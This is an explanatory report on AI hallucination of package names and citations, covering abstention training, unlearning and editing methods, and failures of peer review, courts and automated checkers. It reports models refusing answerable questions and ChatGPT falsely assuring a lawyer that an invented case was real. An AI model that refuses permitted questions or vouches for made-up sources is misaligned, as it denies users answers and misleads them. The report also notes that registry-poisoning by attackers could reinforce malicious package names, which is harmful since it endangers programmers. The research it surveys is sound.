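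Guessing seems to gain little on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got only two more right out of every hundred. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the programming forum Hacker News who wrote of GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstention rate that "Nobody would use something that did that". But SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, and people mostly ask easier ones.

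The mathematics shows that the benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much less models would guess if the scoring changed. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model to do well under two different scoring systems. In Naboulsi's tests of open models, fabrication rose steeply after post-training, but the tests couldn't show that rewards for guessing were the cause.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

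The simplest way to train abstention is refusal fine-tuning. Developers ask the model questions with known answers, sort the questions by whether it gets them right, and train it to express doubt about the ones it gets wrong. R-Tuning, an early version from 2023, trains the model to follow each answer with a statement that it is sure or unsure. The model has to find a cue that separates the two groups of questions, but that cue may not be whether it has learned the fact. In the experiment with fictional people, this training worked less well the more strongly a surname predicted the answer.

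Reinforcement learning can use the penalty directly. In a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the group and less likely if it is below. Suppose that one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The table shows how far each kind of attempt is from the average:

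| Attempt | No penalty for errors | One-point penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" just as much as a wrong answer. The penalty makes training encourage abstaining on this question, but only if at least one of the eight attempts abstains. A model that never says "I don't know" may therefore first need to learn it from examples.

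Rewarding a model for abstaining also can't give it the ability to tell real names from invented ones, and a model that often refuses may still be poor at judging which names are real. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini often gave no usable code, yet of the models tested, it invented the largest share of the packages it named.

### Current scores on a test that penalises errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The company Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes the results. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to a penalty of one point and a threshold of 50%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right:

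$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Scores have risen quickly. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. By spring 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 17%, for Grok 4.20.

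In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 (at its highest effort setting) first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers right. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Older figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and the improvement is probably larger than it looks.

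The two measures favour different behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions and partly right or declined to answer on about 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer in most cases where it didn't give the right one. It has the highest net score because it answers so many questions correctly. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the penalty for a 90% threshold, the same answers would score about −29. The model might have abstained more if the questions had stated that penalty, but someone who needs reliable names can't assume that the model with the highest net score invents the fewest.

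LFM3-1.7B shows the opposite problem. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it can't have learned most of these facts, so it presumably gets a low hallucination rate by declining most of the questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Neither measure is specific to invented names, because the benchmark counts any wrong fact as an error.

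### What abstention costs for real names

In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard made models abstain on some questions they could have answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, and GPT-5 lost about one for every four. The models could give the lost answers, but didn't give them consistently.

Mistaken refusals about real names are likely to involve mostly obscure ones, since the models that abstained most on fake concepts in Jung and Gonen's tests also tended to abstain on rare real ones. Refusals about real names, such as Gemma 4 12B's in Brzezinka's study, are hard to interpret because a model that can't recall a real athlete's career is right to decline to describe it. Refusing is a mistake when the model would have answered correctly, or when it tells the user that a real person or package doesn't exist.

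Users can look up a name that a model refuses to discuss, but it is harder for them to notice when the model avoids suggesting one. A model trained to be cautious might recommend only famous packages and leading cases, and its answer wouldn't show that it had left out a little-known package better suited to the task.

### Training on real packages only

Other methods leave the decision to abstain alone and change which names the model produces. The 2024 study that counted invented packages in 16 models also tried the most obvious approach. The researchers collected the models' own answers, deleted the invented packages, and trained two models on the 560,000 examples that remained. The programming test HumanEval showed what happened to the models' general ability:

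| Model | Invented packages, before and after | HumanEval problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1%, 2.7% | 51.4%, 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3%, 10.3% | 19.6%, 16.4% |

After training, DeepSeek invented 83% fewer packages but solved only half as many problems. A programmer would probably prefer the original model with a registry check. The result shows that training can nearly eliminate invented packages in a small model, but that the model loses much of its ability to solve problems if training changes everything else too.

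Teaching a model new names in this way may also eventually make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 result that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first but raise them later.

### Adaptive Unlearning

Joseph Spracklen, who led the 2024 study, later helped develop a more precise method. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call it Adaptive Unlearning. It works in a loop:

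1. The model writes code for a programming request and lists the packages that the code needs. It does this several times.
2. Software looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. The model trains on these lists many times over, with different treatment for real names, invented names and everything else.
4. When a request stops producing invented packages, or after five rounds, the model rewords it in a way that should still call for the same packages. Then the loop starts again.

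The third step uses a mask that assigns every token to one of three groups. Training raises the probability of tokens in real package names, lowers that of tokens in invented ones, and keeps all other tokens, such as code and punctuation, close to what the model wrote before. When an early version left these other tokens out of the training, the model became much worse at programming and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

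Lowering probabilities is the risky part. An older method, gradient ascent, simply pushes down the logarithm of an invented name's probability. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the push never ends and can damage other abilities. Adaptive Unlearning instead uses a loss that flattens out. If *r* is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(-\beta\ln r)=\ln(1+r^{\beta})$$

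where σ is the logistic function and β controls the strength. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when *r* = 1, and 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. Little is left to gain by pushing further.

In one request, for a web framework that supports two standards called WSGI and ASGI, the original model favoured the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. During training, their probabilities fell to almost zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose to near certainty. The training loop rewards names that exist, whether or not they are useful. `uvicorn` is a useful suggestion, but `wsgiref`, despite having an entry on PyPI, already comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

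The team tested two DeepSeek models and measured programming ability as the average score on four sets of problems:

| Method | 7B model: invented packages | 7B model: programming score | 16B model: invented packages | 16B model: programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

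The share of invented names fell by 88% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one, which lost about four points of programming ability. In the smaller model, the share was 12.1% when training only made real names more likely and 12.4% when it only made invented names less likely, so the two parts work much better together. Gradient ascent did no visible harm to programming in this test, despite its reputation for causing such harm.

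The 88% figure comes from an easy test. The team trained on 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented packages, and tested on 40 requests that ChatGPT had made by rewording those 20. Training had already included other rewordings that called for the same packages, so a model could do well by learning which packages suit 20 tasks. The experiment shows that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

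The change was also less contained than the paper's term "surgical" suggests. The measured shift in the smaller model's output from the original was small for code (0.08) and large for package lists (1.42), as intended, but it was also large for following general instructions (0.99).

### Editing a few parts of the model

*Model editing* changes a small part of a model's weights to correct a specific behaviour. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its method, BOUND, gathers requests for which a model listed both real and invented packages. It scores how strongly the model favours the invented names and finds the five weight matrices that affect that score most. It then adds small trainable corrections to only those matrices.

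Like Adaptive Unlearning, the training makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalises other changes. It used 50 requests and took less than 90 seconds, and the corrections fill only 731 kilobytes. The models' HumanEval scores mostly changed by less than two percentage points.

BOUND had a stronger test than Adaptive Unlearning, because the team tried it on hundreds of requests that it hadn't used for editing, and on two other tasks. These are averages for the three models:

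| Task | Invented packages before | Invented packages after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, edited requests | 44.6% | 9.0% | 80% |
| Recommending packages, other requests | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

The benefit carries over well to new requests of the same kind but fades as the task changes. It is smallest for writing code, which is what most programmers ask for. The measurement may partly explain this, because the team used the original, unedited model to turn the modules in the code into package names, and that model could have invented some names itself.

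### Knowledge of names or caution

Liu and colleagues also counted how many answers named at least one real package, and this exposed several methods that only seemed to work. For Llama 3.1 8B, these were the results for install commands:

| Method | Invented packages | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 66.0% |
| BOUND | 24.9% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuning on real packages | 0% | 0% |
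| ROME, an older editing method | 0% | 0% |

The last two methods have perfect scores because the models stopped naming packages. This fine-tuning used only 50 requests, so its result is weak evidence about the 2024 version, which used 560,000 examples. BOUND had the same problem when the team removed the part of training that makes real names more likely. Across the three models, the invented share fell to about 3%, but only 15% of answers named a real package, compared with 82% for the full method.

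BOUND therefore does more than make models cautious. But it can't have taught them which packages exist in general, because 50 requests mention only a tiny fraction of the names on PyPI. When it helps with a new request, it must draw on something the model had already learned, such as how familiar a name is. It may also make the model fall back on popular packages. The 2024 study found that models that named fewer distinct packages tended to invent less. Counting the answers with at least one real package wouldn't reveal a shift toward popular ones.

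Adaptive Unlearning and fine-tuning do teach the model which names in their training examples are real, as the rise of `uvicorn` shows. To test whether the model also learns this for other names, one could set aside rare real packages and matching fakes before training. More caution would make the model give both kinds less often, while better knowledge of which packages exist would widen the gap between how often it gives real names and fakes. Since training never mentioned these names, a wider gap would mean that the model had become better at using what it already remembered.

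All three methods need a registry during training, so errors in the registry affect what the model learns. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, Adaptive Unlearning will treat it as real and make the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise using a copy of the registry checked for malicious entries. However, the trained model needs no registry lookup when it answers, which helps where nobody has set one up.

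Researchers have tested these methods only on Python packages. Spracklen and colleagues suggest bibliographic databases as another source of training labels, but a reference would be much harder to mask. A package name is a short string that is either real or invented. In the fake psychology reference that *Nature* examined, the three authors and the journal were real, and only the combination was false. Lowering the probability of those authors' names would also make the model less likely to cite papers they did write. Court citations pose the same problem, because the volume and page in a fake citation usually belong to some real case.

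## Why human reviewers miss invented names

No technical remedy catches every invented name, so the last check is often a person. Yet fakes have got past co-authors, peer reviewers, opposing lawyers and judges. One explanation is this argument:

1. Reviewers often judge a name by its form, meaning whether it looks like a real name of its kind.
2. Models reproduce that form well.
3. Checking whether a name exists takes time, so reviewers check few names or none.
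4. An invented name therefore passes about as easily as a real one.

A reference's form helps reviewers spot fakes only if fakes tend to look wrong. Suppose that 1% of references are fake and that 98% of real ones look right. If only 20% of fakes look right, then seeing that a reference looks right lowers the chance that it is fake from 1% to about 0.2%. If 98% of fakes look right too, the chance stays at 1%.

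### Do people judge by form?

People seem to trust an answer more when it merely appears to have sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or made up.

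Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people type in their own questions and rate ChatGPT's answers. Each answer had no links, one link or five, and the links were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, and five links raised trust no more than one. They checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking. Those who checked random links trusted the answer no more than people who saw no links.

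Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted random links less than relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between valid and invalid links. One possible reason is that a random link often leads to an obviously unrelated subject. An invented reference usually fits the subject, so reviewers would not have this clue.

Both experiments measured trust in an answer, not belief that a particular source exists, and the participants weren't professional reviewers. *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, a small experiment from 2023, comes closer to peer review. In it, 13 specialists tried to identify manuscripts that ChatGPT had written. On two less familiar subjects, four of the 13 recognised the fake abstract, and nine recognised the manuscript after also reading its introduction and references. On a very familiar subject, the number rose from seven to ten.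 The specialists saw the introduction and references together, so the result doesn't show whether the references helped them recognise the manuscripts.

There is therefore little direct evidence for the first premise. None of these experiments asked people to tell invented references from real ones, and none tested package names or court cases. For software, the closest evidence is that people downloaded the harmless package that Lanyado published under a name models had invented. That shows people install such packages, but not that the form of the name persuaded them. A better test would put well-formed and badly formed fakes into otherwise identical manuscripts or programs and count how many of each kind reviewers catch.

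### Fakes that don't look right

Most fake references look right. CIDRAP describes a urology paper from the *Lancet* audit that had 18 fake references among the 30 checked. Each fake reference fit the paper's narrow surgical topic and credited real urologists.

Some fakes that got through were much cruder. Xu and colleagues found a paper at NeurIPS 2025 that cites "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a survey preprint that credits one of its sources to "The AI Guy". Probably nobody read that entry, because its form is unlikely to have convinced anyone who did.

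Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers supports this simpler explanation. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake in a submission. The sample is small, but people are more likely to exaggerate their diligence in a survey than to understate it. Good form probably helps a fake reference survive when a reviewer looks at it, but is unnecessary when nobody does.

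### How much a spot check finds

Checking every reference is slow. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 suspicious references in conference papers, and 16 people took about a month to check them by hand. If they had worked full time, that would be about an hour per reference. These were unusually hard cases, and a typical reference takes far less time, but a reviewer with 50 references may still check only a few.

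Random sampling works badly when fakes are rare. If a list of *N* references contains *k* fakes and the reviewer checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

$$1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

For a list of 50 references, this gives:

| Fakes in the list | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 3 | 28% | 50% | 88% |

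The reviewer would have to check 45 of the 50 to have a 90% chance of finding a single fake. Three reviewers who each check five at random together have a 27% chance of finding it.

Most affected papers fall in the first two rows. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers with fakes (91%) had one or two, and the average was 1.4. The true numbers may be higher, because that audit couldn't check references without identifiers. Several fakes can also go unnoticed in a long list. The worst preprint in İlter's study had seven among 336 references, and a random check of five would find at least one of them only 10% of the time. Spot checks work better on papers that are mostly fabricated. For the urology paper, checking five of the 30 references would expose a fake more than 99% of the time.

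A reviewer can improve on these odds by choosing which references to check. Choosing the ones that look odd helps only if invented references tend to look odder than real ones. The reviewer could also check references that support the main claims, or those that a specialist would expect to recognise but doesn't.

The third premise doesn't apply to package names. Software can check them almost instantly, so the time needed for checking is a poor excuse for missing invented ones.

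### What gets past moderators and peer reviewers

arXiv's moderators screen preprints before they appear, but they don't systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted preprints with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts didn't exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators thus tend to reject manuscripts with fakes, probably because of other faults in them. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation.

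They then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals. An estimated 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there after peer review and editing. This figure could be wrong in either direction as a measure of what reviewers miss:

- Some unmatched references are real works that databases don't list, which journals had no reason to remove.
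- Some fakes may have disappeared in ordinary revision without anyone noticing that they were fake.
- The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their fakes.

More selective journals did only slightly better. The rate of nonexistent references was clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

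Reviewers for NeurIPS also missed fake references. GPTZero found 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, or about 1%, though Fortune (2026) puts the number of affected papers at 53 or more. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. GPTZero sells the software that found these fakes, but the references are public, so anyone can check them. We can't tell from this count what share of fakes reviewers missed, because nobody has published how many submissions with fakes they rejected.

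Another conference, ICLR, had GPTZero screen its submissions before acceptance. According to Naddaf and Quill, the software flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 citations for people to check, in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected every manuscript with a confirmed fake but wouldn't say how many there were. There were probably at least 647, because *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) takes part of its test data from 647 rejected ICLR submissions in which the organisers had flagged fabricated references.

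Some publishers may be catching many fakes too. The company Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions to publishers as in published work. This can be consistent with the 85.3% survival rate, because Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that were eventually published, and journals reject many submissions outright. Grounded AI's comparison didn't follow the same papers through review, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

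### Judges and opposing lawyers

Opposing lawyers exposed the fakes in *Mata v. Avianca*, but that doesn't always happen in time.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The invented cases got past both the lawyer and the judge, and the order stood until the wife pointed them out on appeal and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out.

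Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Both later said that staff had used AI in drafting. The reported errors were mostly false quotations and misstatements rather than invented cases, but they show that a judge's chambers can issue text that nobody has checked against its sources.

The opposing side may also be using AI. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, both sides cited nonexistent cases.

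The effort of checking explains these failures less well than it explains failures in peer review, because a court filing often cites far fewer sources than a scientific paper, and a lawyer with a legal database can look up a volume and page quickly. It seems more likely that each person assumed someone else had checked the citations. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, one of three lawyers responsible for a brief with AI-generated fakes had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three had violated the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two.

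### Penalties and certificates

In 2026 arXiv announced that authors may lose the right to submit for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated content. Such evidence includes nonexistent references and a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that the chair of arXiv's computer science section made the announcement in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's site.

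The severe penalty may make authors more careful, but its effect also depends on the chance of being caught, which will stay low if most fakes continue to pass moderation. The condition for returning is also weaker than it looks, because many fakes survive peer review.

Some courts require formal assurance that citations are real. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." Such a rule makes it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance and may prompt some to look up their cases. However, lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, as the Delaware case shows. A certificate is also unreliable if the lawyer checked the citations poorly. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false assurance, so he might have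 signed a certificate in good faith. No study in this literature has measured whether either kind of rule reduces the number of fake citations.

### Automated checkers and their false alarms

Software can check a whole reference list, so sampling is not a problem. But checkers often mistake real references for fakes. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that result in November after checking the papers again. None of the 939 citations first classed as "phantoms" was a fabricated reference. Many were real references that the software had garbled while extracting text from PDF files, for example by joining a DOI to the words after it. Others were probably fragments of tables and captions.

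The new audit, which used the authors' source files instead of PDFs, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first version had missed all 13, nine of them because it had extracted no citations from the papers that contained them.

False alarms are a serious problem when fake references are this rare. Suppose a checker catches every fake but wrongly flags 1% of real references. In 10,000 references, it will flag about 14 fakes and 100 real ones, so only about one flag in eight is right. An honest author with 50 real references has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Rejecting papers automatically would therefore punish many people who did nothing wrong.

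Actual checkers have similar trouble:

| Test | What the checker flagged | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 invalid (29%) |
| Naddaf and Quill | The 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications | 65 with an apparent fake, 22 with genuine references, 13 unclear |
| Tay | 7 of 100 references from two academic search tools | All 7 real |

Checkers also miss fakes that resemble real works. Two of İlter's 13 had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but an altered title and made-up authors, so looking up the number would not expose them. Comparing author lists was of limited help because the software often couldn't find the real paper from the altered title.

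Chatbots are not a good substitute. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid, with web search switched on. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% that guessing would give.

The software is still useful for deciding what people should check. At ICLR, it narrowed more than 700,000 citations to 9,000. A good checker should also distinguish a reference it searched for and couldn't find from one it was unable to check, since İlter found that checkers wrongly flag real works when they treat failed lookups as fakes.

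### Should authors do the checking?

One reply is that reviewers were never supposed to check that references exist. Their job is to judge the methods and the argument, and they assume authors have read what they cite. Most researchers seem to agree. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% said authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, and only 3.2% said reviewers do.

This is a fair answer about blame, and it means the survival figures don't show that reviewers failed at a task they had accepted. But it doesn't solve the problem, because many authors skip the same check. In the survey, 41.5% of respondents admitted to copying references without checking them, and 17.3% of those who use AI had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

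The authors most likely to include fake references may also be the least able to recognise them. Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on arXiv papers with nonexistent references had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. Fake references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, where fewer people could have noticed them.

Even authors who say they checked their references can miss a fake. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited work by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. The reference had an altered title, the wrong journal and a DOI that didn't lead to Cabanac's preprint. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested references and that the team had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. Cabanac noticed the error only because Google Scholar alerted him to the citation,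 which couldn't have happened if the cited author had been invented too.

It would be more practical to have software check every reference at submission, then ask authors for a copy of each work it can't find or a working link to it. Authors can usually provide this quickly if the work is real, and reviewers would not have to search for it. In the survey, 70% of researchers strongly supported automatic checks at submission and only 3% opposed them.

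Checking before publication matters because publishers rarely correct papers afterwards. When Topaz and colleagues completed the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.
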